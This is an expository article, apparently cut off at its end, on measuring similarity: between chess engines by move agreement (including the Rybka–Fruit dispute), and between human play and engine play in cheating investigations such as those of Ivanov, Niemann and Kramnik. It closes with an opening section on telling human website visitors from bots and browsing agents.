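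That spread is too large to be due to chance in the choice of positions. If every unrelated pair had a true agreement rate of 45.7%, a sample of 8,238 positions would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.55 points. Some unrelated engines are therefore more alike than others, and adding positions will not remove the difference. The evidence-per-position calculation leaves out this variation because it assumes a known agreement rate for unrelated engines.

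Whittington compared each Stockfish version with its predecessors, and did the same for Komodo, to see how quickly related engines diverge. He assumed about one release a year and averaged the scores for all pairs the same distance apart.

| Years of development between versions | Stockfish | Komodo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.7% | 74.4% |
| 2 | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| 3 | 58.7% | 62.4% |
| 4 | 53.7% | 59.9% |
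| 5 | 50.0% | 58.1% |
| 6 | 46.5% | 56.9% |
| 7 | 44.0% | – |
| 8 | 40.9% | – |
| 9 | 39.1% | – |

Stockfish 10 matched the moves of Stockfish 1, released nine years earlier, no more often than it matched those of an unrelated engine. That figure comes from a single pair of versions, but the decline towards it is smooth. A low score therefore does not show that an engine's author started from scratch, because the author may have been changing the engine for a long time.

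Other engines instead became more similar to Stockfish. Shredder, a commercial engine, had at most 45% similarity to recent Stockfish versions before its version 13, which reached 65% and was rated more than 300 points higher than the previous release. Houdini's similarity to Stockfish rose from 40% to 62% between versions 4 and 5. Fire 7.1 chose the same move as Stockfish 7 in 78% of positions, which is higher than the average for two Stockfish versions one year apart.

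Whittington and Schröder then repeated the test on 160,000 positions, drawn from a collection of a billion and divided evenly between the opening, two stages of the middlegame and the endgame. In *Similarity Report 2019 Addendum*, they found that Fire matched Stockfish 7 in 70% to nearly 90% of positions, depending on the phase of the game. Shredder's and Komodo's jumps also appeared in every phase. The results therefore don't depend on Dailey's particular set of 8,238 positions.

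### The 60% line

Users of Dailey's tool came to treat 60% as the threshold for suspecting a copy. Some programmers wanted 55% and others 65%, and most settled on 60% without deriving it from data. The 2019 report calls this threshold a political line.

Engines known to be related can fall on either side of the 60% threshold. Fabien Letouzey published the source code of his engine Fruit 2.1 in 2005, and several programmers openly built on it. Toga 3.0, one of the resulting engines, agrees with Fruit 2.1 in 63.6% of positions. Fruit 2.3, another acknowledged derivative, agrees in 59.3% and so would be classed as unrelated. The amount of development needed to fall below 60% also varies, from less than three years for Stockfish to about four for Komodo.

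The threshold also depends on the positions, and according to the Simex documentation, each set of positions needs its own thresholds. When Schröder tried Simex on a well-known set of 1,500 test positions, he got very high similarity between engines because the positions were too easy.

Dailey objected to using any cutoff. Hyatt had warned that with enough programs, some unrelated pair would reach 70% by accident, much as two people in a small group often share a birthday. Dailey replied that the tool produces "a statistic" and could not return a false positive, because its output is not a claim about who copied whom. He had found an extremely high match between Houdini and the open-source engine RobboLito, which he took to mean only that the two often play the same move.

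He also thought the birthday comparison misleading. Someone who suspects that a program copies Crafty compares it with Crafty and several control programs, rather than searching all pairs of engines for a match. If Crafty is by far the closest, they have circumstantial evidence that justifies a proper investigation. Hair calculated that if unrelated engines agree 65% of the time and the threshold is 70%, an investigator who checks five innocent engines on 100 positions has a 55% chance of accusing at least one. With 8,000 positions, the chance is practically zero.

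Hair's calculation accounts for bad luck in a small sample, but not for an innocent pair whose true agreement rate is above 70%, which could happen if both authors read the same published code. Dailey thought it would probably be foolish to pursue a case when the similarity is very low, unless there was other convincing evidence. That works for a recent copy, but by this standard Stockfish 10 would not be suspected of descending from Stockfish 1.

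### Convergence of strong engines

Strong engines, like strong human players, may agree because they find the same good moves. Similarity rises with thinking time, which suggests that this happens. An engine that gets much stronger could therefore become much more similar to another engine without borrowing from it. This is a serious alternative explanation for Shredder 13, which became much stronger and much more like Stockfish in the same release.

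The data count against the explanation that Shredder 13 simply learned to find good moves. It is most similar to Stockfish 6 and 7, and its similarity to Stockfish 9 and 10 is below 60%. Those later versions are stronger, so an engine that had only learned to find good moves should have agreed with them at least as often. The engines also looked only one move ahead, which leaves them little chance to find the objectively best move. And strong engines do not always agree. Hair's 37 engines included Houdini 1.5, Rybka 4, Stockfish 2.0 and Komodo 1.3, all among the best of their day, and no two of these four were unusually similar.

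A peak at one particular version of Stockfish is good evidence that this version influenced Shredder's evaluation. Schröder's site interprets this as borrowing from open-source code, and notes that it makes sense to learn from a stronger evaluation. But a programmer can also borrow without copying code, by reading another engine's source and reimplementing its ideas, or by adjusting an engine's weights until its moves or scores resemble a stronger engine's. In TalkChess' *Pairwise Analysis of Chess Engine Move Selections*, a contributor pointed out that someone could adjust the weights by watching a rival play, without ever seeing its code, and would almost by definition end up with a high match rate.

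A clustering of engines by their moves put the commercial program Fritz 11 so close to Rybka that some observers declared it a copy. Analysis of Fritz's code appears to clear it of copying, according to Watkins in *A Critical Analysis of the Four Parts of Riis*. One theory is that the Fritz team had legitimately tuned their program to match Rybka's moves.

Onno is a more direct example because its author, Onno Garms, said that he studied Fruit's source closely, adopted many of its algorithms and then wrote a new engine with none of its code. In Hair's test, Onno matched Fruit 2.1 in 67.8% of positions. If Garms's account is right, move agreement cannot distinguish a copy of an engine's code from a new implementation of its ideas. Garms suggested looking instead for shared implementation quirks, such as an identical bug in how two programs read their commands.

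### The Rybka dispute

Vasik Rajlich released Rybka 1.0 Beta in December 2005, about six months after Letouzey published Fruit 2.1. Rybka was the world's strongest engine for several years and won the World Computer Chess Championship every year from 2007 to 2010. Rajlich said from the start that he had gone through Fruit's source code "forwards and backwards" and taken many things from it.

An engine called Strelka helped turn this into a scandal. When it appeared in 2007, users noticed that it gave the same analysis as Rybka in a variety of positions. Rajlich said Strelka 2.0 was a copy of Rybka 1.0 Beta, but Strelka's author said he had based it on Fruit. If both were right, Rybka had to be close to Fruit.

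van den Herik, Plaat and colleagues, in *Plagiarism in Game Programming Competitions*, describe what followed from the point of view of the International Computer Games Association (ICGA), which runs the championship. One of them, David Levy, was its president. In March 2011 a group of programmers that included Letouzey, Dailey and Schröder asked the ICGA to investigate. The ICGA set up a panel of experts, and of those who voted, sixteen found that Rajlich had broken the rules and none disagreed. In June 2011 the ICGA stripped Rybka of its titles and banned Rajlich for life.

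The rule required each program to be the original work of its developers, who had to name the authors of any code they had used. It listed "playing nearly all moves the same" as one possible sign of a derivative. But the panel's case was about code. Rajlich had not kept Rybka's source, so the investigators translated the machine instructions of the program that users ran into readable form.

The panel concluded that almost all of Rybka 1.0 Beta's evaluation function came from Fruit. The two programs used the same formulas to calculate their piece-square tables, which give each piece a bonus or penalty for the square it stands on, and they measured king safety and piece mobility in the same way. When the panel compared the evaluation features of several engines, Rybka and Fruit overlapped by 7.5 standard deviations more than other pairs. An earlier, unreleased version of Rybka contained hundreds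 of lines that appeared to come from Crafty, including obsolete code that Hyatt had left in by accident. The obsolete code is especially hard to explain by shared ideas, because another programmer would have had no reason to write it.

The panel's report did not use move similarity. Søren Riis, a computer scientist at Queen Mary University of London who moderated Rybka's online forum, thought this a serious omission. Riis (2012) argued in *A Gross Miscarriage of Justice in Computer Chess (part two)* that how a chess program plays matters more than anything else about it. He cited a clustering that Kai Laskos made with Dailey's tool, in which Rybka 1.0 Beta fell outside the group of Fruit's descendants. Miguel Ballicora, who wrote the engine Gaviota, had found with a larger data set that Rybka was no closer to Fruit than unrelated engines were.

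Hair's figures could support both sides. The last column gives the distance from the average for unrelated engines, in standard deviations. Hair recalculated the average and the spread for each engine he tested, so these distances are only roughly comparable.

| Pair | Same move | Standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| Houdini 1.00 and RobboLito | 71.2% | 9.9 |
| Loop 2007 and Fruit 2.1 | 71.1% | 9.7 |
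| Onno 1.0.4 and Fruit 2.1 | 67.8% | 8.7 |
| Rybka 1.0 Beta and Strelka 2.0 | 66.8% | 8.7 |
| Rybka 1.0 Beta and Fruit 2.1 | 56.9% | 4.7 |
| Aristarch 4.50 and List 5.12 | 54.8% | 3.9 |
| Average of 666 pairs | 45.7% | 0 |

Rybka is much closer to Fruit than two random engines would be to each other, but not nearly as close to Fruit as Loop or Onno. Leaving out Strelka and a later Rybka, six engines matched Fruit more often than Rybka 1.0 Beta did. In *Adam Hair's article on Pairwise comparison of engines* on TalkChess, Hair noted that Ballicora and Mark Watkins, a University of Sydney mathematician who had analysed Rybka's code for the panel, reached opposite conclusions from the similarity data. Their findings are compatible because Ballicora asked which family an engine belongs to, whereas Watkins asked whether the match was higher than normal. Hair himself thought the data showed only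 that Fruit influenced Rybka.

Hair's standard deviations probably exaggerate how unusual the middle rows are. He picked his 37 engines because they were not very similar, which narrowed the spread. Even among these engines, three of the 666 pairs were more than three deviations above the average, where a normal distribution would predict about one. A score of 4.7 is well outside the range for unrelated engines, but it would be wrong to call it "one in a million".

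Watkins replied to Riis that move similarity was irrelevant once investigators could examine the program directly. He noted that the tools' builders recommended them for deciding which engines to investigate. A programmer might take a quarter of someone else's work and still score low, and it would be odd for that score to outweigh direct evidence of what was taken. This argument is sound as far as it goes, and the Stockfish table supports it, but it also means that the ICGA's case depends entirely on the code analysis.

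Riis attacked that analysis too. In *A Gross Miscarriage of Justice in Computer Chess (part four)* (2012), he pointed out that some of the most striking evidence compared Fruit's code with "Rybka" code that the investigators had written themselves. Hyatt, who helped lead the investigation, later acknowledged that they had made this reconstruction resemble Fruit as closely as possible. Many different source programs can produce the same machine instructions, so nobody could know what source code Rajlich had written. Riis also complained that Rybka's commercial rivals were allowed to sit on the panel and vote.

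Watkins answered that the document called its code a functional equivalent, and that the comparison did not depend on the wording of the source. Changing 17 or 18 numbers and four to six lines of Fruit's code would reproduce Rybka's piece-square tables exactly. He challenged people to find an engine unrelated to Fruit that needed so few changes, and nobody found one. He also separated the choice of features from the weight given to each. Rajlich had tuned the weights himself, but about 20 features matched, often in their details. Even a simple bonus for a rook on the seventh rank can be defined in different ways, since some engines give it only when the enemy king is on the eighth rank or a pawn remains on the seventh.

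Riis's reconstruction argument weakens the claim that Rajlich literally pasted code, which cannot be proved from the surviving program. It has less force against the charge that he took over Fruit's evaluation as a whole, which is what the ICGA had to show under its rule.

Watkins came close to connecting the moves with the code by putting Rybka's evaluation numbers into Fruit, as far as the two designs allowed, and comparing the result with Rybka. The two engines chose the same move in about 60% of positions. Schröder, who by then had taken Rajlich's side, argued in Open Chess' *FIDE Rules on ICGA* that this was far too low for two supposedly identical evaluations. Watkins replied that the engines still differed in their search and in some features, and that certain engines agree with themselves only 65 to 70% of the time when run twice. Dailey's tool stops an engine after a fixed time,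 so small variations in computer speed can change its move.

Schröder's one-move test would have removed most of the influence of search, but it does not work on Rybka, which disguises its search depth and has faults in its time control. The 2019 report therefore lists Rybka's results as unreliable.

The panel examined versions up to Rybka 2.3.2a, but the annulled titles ran to 2010. Watkins himself says that the grandmaster Larry Kaufman rewrote the evaluation for Rybka 3, released in 2008, and that it differed markedly from the earlier one. The moves fit this account, since Rybka 2.3.2a matched Fruit 2.1 in 57.3% of positions, while Rybka 3 and Rybka 4 are not among Hair's unusual matches with Fruit. The case against the early versions is therefore considerably stronger than the case against those that won the later championships.

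In 2013 the ICGA rewrote its rule to let the tournament director test a program for similarity with others and to require developers to keep their source code for at least a year after the event. A program's moves can raise suspicion, and its source code can be checked to settle the matter.

Rajlich also took the matter to the international chess federation, FIDE, whose ethics records name him and Whittington as the complainants against the ICGA. The ethics commission decided the case in 2014 and delivered its ruling in 2015. According to a forum post quoted in Chess for All Ages' *The Rybka* (2015), the commission found that the ICGA had imposed a lifetime ban without a clear basis in its statutes and without sufficient procedural protection for Rajlich, gave it a warning, and invited it to change its statutes. The quoted passages concern the punishment and do not clear Rybka of deriving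 from Fruit.

Whittington had a part in the complaint and helped write the 2019 similarity report, so readers have reason to check the report, just as Levy's position gives them reason to check the ICGA's account. The report's measurements are fairly easy to check because anyone can download Simex and run it. The old quarrel could more easily have influenced the interpretation of the 60% line.

### Fat Fritz 2 and neural evaluation

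In the summer of 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network, of a type called NNUE, to evaluate positions. It replaces hand-written rules about pawns and kings with numbers learned from scored positions. Other engine authors soon did the same, and some used Stockfish's networks directly.

By March 2021, Rebel's *NNUE Research Project* (2021) treated it as common knowledge that counting matching moves does not work for such engines. One likely reason is that many networks learn from positions that a few strong engines have scored, so that separate authors end up with similar judgments. Schröder proposed comparing the scores that engines give to positions, and used two measures. The first is the root-mean-square difference, the square root of the average squared gap between two engines' scores, which is lower for more similar engines. The second, confusingly also called SIM,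 sorts the positions by how close the two scores are and calculates

SIM = (1.25 × number very close + number close) / number of positions.

The measure can exceed 100%, so it is not a percentage of matching moves. Of 8,227 positions, Stockfish 13 and Stockfish 12 had very close scores in 2,592 and close scores in 2,061, which gives 64.4%.

Schröder used the method on Fat Fritz 2, an engine that the German company ChessBase began selling in February 2021. Fat Fritz 2 was Stockfish's program with a different network. Stockfish's developers sued ChessBase that July for breaching their open-source licence, and the two sides settled in November 2022.

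| Comparison | Root-mean-square difference | SIM |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 13 and Fat Fritz 2, 100 milliseconds | 50.9 | 70.7% |
| Stockfish 13 and Fat Fritz 2, 500 milliseconds | 45.2 | 78.1% |
| Stockfish 13 and Stockfish 12 | 59.9 | 64.4% |
| Stockfish 12 and Igel 2.9 | 69.4 | 57.1% |
| Stockfish 12 and Igel 2.8 | 108.6 | 32.1% |

Fat Fritz 2 was closer to Stockfish 13 than Stockfish 12 was. The test was right in that Fat Fritz 2 was mostly Stockfish. But each engine searched for a tenth of a second or more, and Fat Fritz 2 shared Stockfish's search code, so we cannot tell from the figures how much of the similarity came from the search rather than the network. The Igel results are encouraging because the engine's similarity to Stockfish changed sharply when its author switched networks. Schröder cautioned that he had too little data for firm conclusions. A repeat of the test in December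 2021 gave Fat Fritz 2 a slightly lower SIM of 67.9%.

Comparing scores by their root-mean-square difference creates a new way to miss a copy. If a programmer doubled all of a network's scores, the engine would rank moves in the same order, but the difference from the original would be large. Ballicora's earlier work avoids this problem by comparing evaluation scores with a rank correlation, which depends only on how similarly two engines order positions. In that comparison, the closest engines included Loop and Fruit 2.2.1, a pair that move matching had also linked.

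Stockfish removed the last of its hand-written evaluation in version 16.1, released in 2024, and by 2026 neural networks dominated top-level computer chess. When an engine is limited to searching one move ahead, its choices now mostly reflect its network's evaluation. The 2019 figures, including the 30 to 40% baseline and the 60% line, come from engines with hand-written evaluations, and Schröder had already expected neural engines to have a different baseline. The question of copying has also changed, because a programmer can write all of an engine's code and still train its network on another engine's scores, a form of distillation.

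## Deciding whether a human's moves came from an engine

To check whether a player secretly consulted an engine during a game, an investigator can analyse the same positions with an engine and count how often the player's move matched its first choice. But honest players often match it too. According to *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* (Regan, 2025), a player rated 2100 can expect to match the first choice of Stockfish 16 on about 50% of moves. The expected figure ranges only from 39% for a player rated 1400 to 61% for one rated 2800.

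Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and an international master, built the statistical test that the chess federation FIDE uses when a player is suspected of using an engine. It is a form of verification, checking whether an honest player of a certain strength made the moves. It doesn't try to identify the engine that may have helped, and it can work without that engine because strong engines often choose the same moves.

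### From engine values to a z-score

Regan runs an engine that scores every legal move in each position, up to about 50 moves. The gaps between the scores indicate how hard the best move is to find. If the best move is worth three pawns more than any other, nearly everyone will play it. If the top four moves are within a tenth of a pawn of each other, even a grandmaster will often choose a different one than the engine does.

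A model then turns the gaps into a probability for each move. Its two main settings are sensitivity, which is roughly how well the player notices small differences in value, and consistency, which is roughly how reliably the player avoids large mistakes. For each rating level, Regan takes thousands of games by players at that level and adjusts the settings until the model correctly projects how often those players matched the engine and how much value they lost when they didn't.

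For position i, let rᵢ be the projected probability that an honest player of the given rating plays the engine's first choice. Let mᵢ be 1 if the player did so and 0 otherwise. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, write the score as

z = (Σ mᵢ − Σ rᵢ) / √(Σ rᵢ(1 − rᵢ)).

The z-score is the number of matches beyond expectation divided by the standard deviation of that number for honest players. Suppose a player faces three positions where the projected probabilities of matching the engine are 0.95, 0.5 and 0.3, and matches it in all of them. The expected number of matches is 1.75 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the z-score is 1.25 / 0.71, or about 1.8. The nearly forced move, with probability 0.95, adds almost nothing to either number in the division, so a run of obvious recaptures hardly counts against a player.

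Moves from one game are not independent, so Regan widens the standard deviation by 15%, a figure he got by simulating tens of thousands of nine-game performances from real games. He also leaves out the first eight moves, later moves that follow known theory, repeated positions, and positions where either side is ahead by more than three pawns.

### Borislav Ivanov at the Zadar Open

In December 2012 Borislav Ivanov, an untitled Bulgarian player rated 2227, performed at a 2697 level over nine games at the Zadar Open in Croatia. Other players suspected him of using a computer, and commentators ran his games through engines. One commentator, Valeri Lilov, said that 98% of the moves were the engine's. Regan analysed the games in a report he sent to the Association of Chess Professionals and published through the University at Buffalo (2013).

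After the exclusions, 258 of Ivanov's moves remained. Regan gave most weight to the settings for a 2300 player, because Ivanov's rating rose to 2342 after the tournament. In the model's training games, players of that strength matched the engine Rybka 3 about 50% of the time. Ivanov's positions had somewhat clearer best moves than usual, so the model projected 53.2% for him, but he matched 69.0%.

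That is 178 matching moves, compared with the 137 the model predicted. The standard deviation is about 7.5 moves, or 8.6 after the widening, so the z-score is 41 / 8.6, or about 4.7. Regan repeated the calculation with other assumptions.

| Engine | Assumed rating | Projected agreement | Actual agreement | Adjusted z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rybka 3 | 2200 | 51.9% | 69.0% | 5.09 |
| Rybka 3 | 2300 | 53.2% | 69.0% | 4.72 |
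| Rybka 3 | 2700 | 58.5% | 69.0% | 3.21 |
| Houdini 3 | 2300 | 52.2% | 64.1% | 3.51 |

A separate test, based on the size of mistakes, gave a similar result. Over the nine games, Ivanov's mistakes lost a total of 7.95 pawns of value, against a projected 21.48 for a 2300 player, a z-score of 3.73. The quality of his moves corresponded to a rating of 3061, with a lower confidence limit of 2815. His opponents played at about 2476, within the margin of error of their average rating of 2572, so unusually poor play on their part does not explain his wins.

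An honest player reaches a z-score of 4.72 about once in 848,103 attempts if the bell curve holds that far out. Regan had checked the curve against simulated performances only up to 4.00, so these odds are an extrapolation. The figure also depends on the engine and is much lower for Houdini, although Regan had not yet calibrated the model for Houdini and called that result provisional. Neither engine's match rate came near Lilov's 98%. Even when Regan counted any of Houdini's top three moves as a match, the rate was 91.6%, compared with the 80.7% he would have expected from an ordinary 2300 player.

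As a control, Regan used a simpler measurement he had already applied to 5,352 performances in open tournaments. Ivanov's 68.8% agreement with the engine ranked sixth on that measure. Some players with higher figures had never attracted suspicion, and one, the grandmaster Le Quang Liem, lost more games than he won. Their positions had more obvious best moves, so their z-scores were smaller.

Regan called the result about as strong as a move-matching test could reasonably produce, but he kept to his policy of treating statistics as secondary to physical or observational evidence.

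### False alarms and base rates

The chance that Ivanov was honest depends on both the figure of one in 848,103 and the prior odds, here the rate of cheating among the players tested.

A z-score of 4 or more occurs by chance about once in 31,600 honest performances. According to Regan, FIDE events with prizes generate nearly 100,000 performances a year. If FIDE tested them all, about three honest players would reach 4 every year. The share of flagged players who are innocent depends on how many cheats are among those tested. Regan puts the cheating rate at about one in 10,000 for in-person chess, or perhaps one in 5,000, and at about one in 50 online. At the lower in-person rate, 100,000 performances would include about ten cheats. Even if the test caught all ten, about one flagged player in four would be innocent.

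The table applies the same calculation to the z-scores that appear in FIDE's rules. The last two columns assume that the test catches every cheat, so they are upper limits.

| z-score | Honest performances that reach it | False alarms per 100,000 | Odds that a flagged player cheated, in person | Odds that a flagged player cheated, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 1 in 161 | 621 | 1 to 62 | 3 to 1 |
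| 4.00 | 1 in 31,600 | 3.2 | 3 to 1 | 640 to 1 |
| 4.25 | 1 in 93,600 | 1.1 | 9 to 1 | 1,900 to 1 |
| 5.00 | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.03 | 350 to 1 | 71,000 to 1 |

Nobody knows how far below these limits the true odds lie. Regan's seminar notes, the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 6A*, say that there are still few unambiguous cases of in-person cheating for measuring how many cheats the test misses. If only one cheat in ten reached a z-score of 5, the in-person odds would fall from 350:1 to 35:1.

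The notes give better evidence on the rate of false alarms. Regan tests the model on artificial players whose games he draws at random from many real ones, and on large tournaments. At the 2024 Cambridge International Open, for instance, the model projected that players would choose the engine's second-ranked move in 17.7% of 28,176 positions, and they did so in 18.0%. It was much less accurate about the types of move players chose, projecting that 22.0% would be captures when 27.6% were. The main tests don't use the type of move, but this shows that the model predicts the quality of people's moves more accurately than their type.

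Another problem is counting the same evidence twice, which happens when an investigator picks a player because a quick engine check looked suspicious and then computes a z-score from the same games. Regan therefore asks for an independent reason to test someone, such as odd behaviour at the board. But he points out that a score as rare as Ivanov's would be hard to put down to luck even if someone had searched every recorded nine-game performance by players rated above 2300, because there have been far fewer than 850,000 such performances.

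For routine monitoring, Regan uses a faster screening test, which compares players with broad averages for their rating and ignores the details of their positions. It scores players on the scale of heads in 100 coin tosses, where the expected score is 50 and the standard deviation is 5. In 2023 a player rated in the 1400s scored 75, five standard deviations above the expected score, while taking only four points from nine games. A high screening score can lead to the full test, which takes hours of computing per game. The full test often puts the player in the normal range, because the best moves in those positions were more obvious than average.

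### The evidence FIDE requires

FIDE's disciplinary body first considered statistical evidence in two cases from tournaments in 2014 and 2015. It found the evidence decisive, according to FIDE's *Motivation*, which gives the combined reasons for both decisions. An earlier version of FIDE's rules, *Annex 7.8.2*, set one threshold for all chess. A z-score of 4.25 or higher allowed FIDE to assume cheating unless the player could show that fair play was more likely.

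Under FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations*, which took effect in November 2024, a z-score above 4.25 online or 5.00 over the board creates a presumption of cheating even without other evidence, and the player must prove innocence in any disciplinary case that follows. When there is other evidence, a z-score of 2.50 or higher may count in support. FIDE approves only Regan's method in the regulations. The method now combines three tests into a single z-score: agreement with the engine's first choice, agreement with any move of equal value, and the average size of mistakes.

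The regulations justify the online threshold with Bayesian reasoning like that in the table. By their estimate, a score of 4.25 gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 against fair play at the observed rate of online cheating. FIDE considers 99% to 99.9% confidence enough to meet the Court of Arbitration for Sport's standard of proof, "comfortable satisfaction", and these odds are near the top of that range. The over-the-board threshold is higher because cheating is rarer there.

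Under these rules, Ivanov's 4.72 would not have established cheating by itself, but it could have supported a case built on other evidence. FIDE treats a complaint as "manifestly unfounded" if it rests only on the unsupported assumption that someone is playing above their rating, and can warn the person who filed it.

### The moves of a single game

Accusations often concern one brilliant game, where the statistics are much weaker. David Barnes and Julio Hernandez-Castro, of the University of Kent, studied a large collection of games in which they were highly confident that nobody had cheated, focusing on those an investigator could easily mistake for engine play. On the page for their software, *A UCI-based Chess Game Analyser*, they conclude that there is a serious risk of numerous false alarms, and that the moves of a single game are in general unsafe even as initial evidence of cheating.

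Their measures were the share of moves that the engine rated equal to its own first choice, and the average loss of value per move. Neither has a definitive value for a given game. An engine's preferences change as it searches deeper, so the share of matching moves changes with the search depth. It can also change between two runs at the same depth if the engine uses several processor threads, because the threads may finish in a different order each time.

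An investigator can make the result repeatable by fixing the engine's settings, as Regan does by using a set depth and a single thread. The choice of depth is still arbitrary, but it matters less over many games. When Regan searched deeper with Houdini or Stockfish in the Ivanov case, the overall match rate did not change appreciably. But in a single game with 22 moves to analyse, the rate can shift by nine percentage points if the engine's top move changes in two positions. Regan adds that accusers sometimes count a match if the engine ranks the player's move first at any time during its search, which inflates the total.

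One game can prove little, as Ivanov's figures show. He averaged 29 analysed moves per game, so the standard deviation for a single game is about ten percentage points after Regan's widening. Against a projection of 53%, even perfect agreement would give a z-score of only about 4.7, below FIDE's threshold for over-the-board play. Single games also far outnumber tournament performances. Regan put the number of games in databases at just under ten million, and each game has two players. If all of them played honestly, about 600 single-game records would have a z-score above 4 by chance.

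### Whether good moves follow hard positions

Regan's formula adds up a player's matches with an engine's moves, so their order doesn't affect the result. Turk and Polson argue that the order is evidence. Honest players tend to play worse as positions become more complicated, whereas a player using an engine may play unusually well just after a position becomes hard.

To measure this, they give each move t a complexity c, based on how much the engine's scores for its leading moves differ, and a quality q, based on how little value the move lost. Both count as deviations from a typical level. The main statistic, which mathematicians call a Lévy area, is

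A = ½ Σ (cₜ₋₁qₜ − cₜqₜ₋₁).

Suppose complexity over three moves is 0, 1, 0. If an assisted player makes a good move just after the hard position, so that their quality is 0, 0, 1, then A is ½. If an honest player makes a mistake in the hard position, so that their quality is 0, −1, 0, then A is 0.

The test gives each game a p-value, the share of honest reference games that look at least as unusual. A formula converts the p-value into a factor that multiplies the total evidence. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the total by 4.45, while a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.64. The test flags the player when the total reaches 100. By Ville's inequality, the chance that an honest player's total ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however often the investigator checks. With a test designed for a fixed number of games, each repeated check during a tournament adds another chance of a false alarm.

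Turk and Polson tried the test on simulated games with 40 analysed moves each. They set quality to

qₜ = (1 − θ)(−cₜ) + θ(1.4 cₜ₋₁) + noise,

where θ is the strength of the engine's help, from 0 for an honest player to 1. They ran 400 matches of up to 60 games at each level.

| Strength of help (θ) | AUROC from one game | Matches flagged within 60 games | Median games before the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
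| 0 (honest) | – | 0% | – |
| 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.8% | – |
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 2.5% | – |
| 0.50 | 0.62 | 46% | 27 |
| 0.70 | 0.71 | 98% | 14 |

None of the 400 honest matches triggered the flag, consistent with the 1% guarantee. The test catches strong help but almost never catches slight help, so Turk and Polson stress that passing it does not show a player is innocent. They propose the order test as an addition to Regan's. When they simulated help that raised accuracy evenly on every move, simple measures of engine matches and move quality separated assisted from honest games perfectly, while the order test scored only 0.59.

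The detection rates come from assisted games generated by an equation that already contains the pattern the test measures. They therefore show only that the test works if real engine help produces that pattern, and nobody has yet tested it on real assisted games. An honest player might produce a similar pattern by thinking for a long time about a difficult position and then playing the prepared follow-up. The guarantee also requires reference games that represent the player's current honest play. Turk and Polson write that an innocent player could look unusual after improving, playing new openings or switching to a different time limit.

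The 1% limit applies to each player, so FIDE could not use the test to monitor everyone. Among 100,000 honest players, it could flag up to 1,000. To match the false-positive rate of one in 3.5 million behind FIDE's over-the-board threshold, the product would have to reach 3.5 million. Under the strongest simulated help, evidence grew by 0.313 nats per game. At that rate, the product would take about 48 games to reach 3.5 million, compared with about 15 to reach 100.

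### Carlsen, Niemann and Kramnik

In September 2022 the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, lost to the American grandmaster Hans Niemann at the Sinquefield Cup in St Louis, withdrew from the tournament and insinuated that Niemann had cheated. Niemann admitted to cheating in unrated online games as a teenager but denied cheating over the board. FIDE's *Decision on the Magnus Carlsen / Hans Niemann case* reports that investigators found no evidence that he had cheated at the Sinquefield Cup or in other over-the-board tournaments in the previous three years.

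Regan's analysis was an important part of that finding. Chess.com's *Carlsen Not Guilty On 3/4 Counts In Niemann Ruling* reports that Regan examined the Sinquefield Cup and 13 other tournaments and found no statistical support for cheating. But ChessBase's *FIDE Ethics Commission fines Carlsen 10,000 euros* reports that the commission also accepted Carlsen's argument that statistics would be very unlikely to detect help with a single move at the top level. The arithmetic supports his argument, since one extra match in a sample the size of Ivanov's raises the z-score by about 0.12.

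The commission cleared Carlsen of making a reckless accusation, because Niemann's confession and a report by Chess.com gave Carlsen reasonable grounds for suspicion, but it fined him €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason. Niemann had also sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for at least $100 million. ChessArena's *Magnus Carlsen was found guilty and is fined with €10k* reports that the federal court dismissed the suit but left some issues open, and that the parties settled in August 2023, so the lawsuit produced no verdict on whether Niemann had cheated.

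Vladimir Kramnik, another former world champion, accused players more systematically. From 2023 he posted statistics about named players on social media, mostly from online blitz, and invited readers to draw their own conclusions. One target was Hikaru Nakamura, who had scored 45.5 points in 46 online games. The probability of such a streak depends heavily on how strong the opponents are. A player with a 92% chance of winning each game should have about nine runs of 46 straight wins in 5,000 games. With an 85% chance, the expected number falls to 0.4. Turk and Polson cite a Bayesian analysis, co-written by Polson, that put the probability of Nakamura's innocence at about 99.6%.

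FIDE asked several experts to examine Kramnik's claims, and its *Case no. 12/2025* (2026) records that they considered accuracy scores and performance ratings unreliable as proof of misconduct. The grandmaster David Smerdon applied Kramnik's own parameters to the 50 leading blitz players on Chess.com and found that their streaks fitted normal variation. Regan found no evidence of cheating in the games that Nakamura and Daniel Naroditsky, another of Kramnik's targets, played in Chess.com's weekly blitz event.

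Kramnik replied that the experts had misunderstood him, because he looked for "overperforming streaks", not winning streaks. Because he had not published his full method and refused to answer the investigators' questions, the ethics chamber held that the experts' report could not definitively prove his method unreliable. That proof was unnecessary, because FIDE's code forbids unjustified accusations as well as false ones. By a majority, the chamber decided that an unvalidated method did not justify publicly linking named players to cheating, even if it might justify a private inquiry. The chairman dissented, arguing that publishing statistics is not in itself an accusation.

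In July 2026 the chamber banned Kramnik from FIDE chess for two years, with the second year suspended, after also finding him guilty of bullying. He has appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, according to Life.ru's *Крамник оспорил в CAS свою годовую дисквалификацию за нарушение этики* (2026).

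## Identifying the model behind a web-browsing agent

Website owners have long had to tell human visitors from scripts, which can copy a site's content, buy up tickets or flood it with spam. Some visitors are now web-browsing agents, language models that read pages and then click, scroll and type for a user. A site's owner can record every action on a page, and that record may reveal which model is visiting.

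### Human or bot

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web, released a bot detector called Precursor in July 2026. Elmore and Wolters, in *Introducing Precursor*, explain what it looks for in mouse movement. People tend to move the cursor in arcs because the wrist pivots, and even a steady hand trembles slightly. They also take a moment to click a checkbox after seeing it. Bots often move the cursor in straight lines or perfectly smooth curves, and they click more precisely than any person could. Programmers can add random noise to hide this, but the bot's rhythm still tends to differ from a person's over a long visit, so Precursor collects evidence throughout. The announcement gives no error rates.

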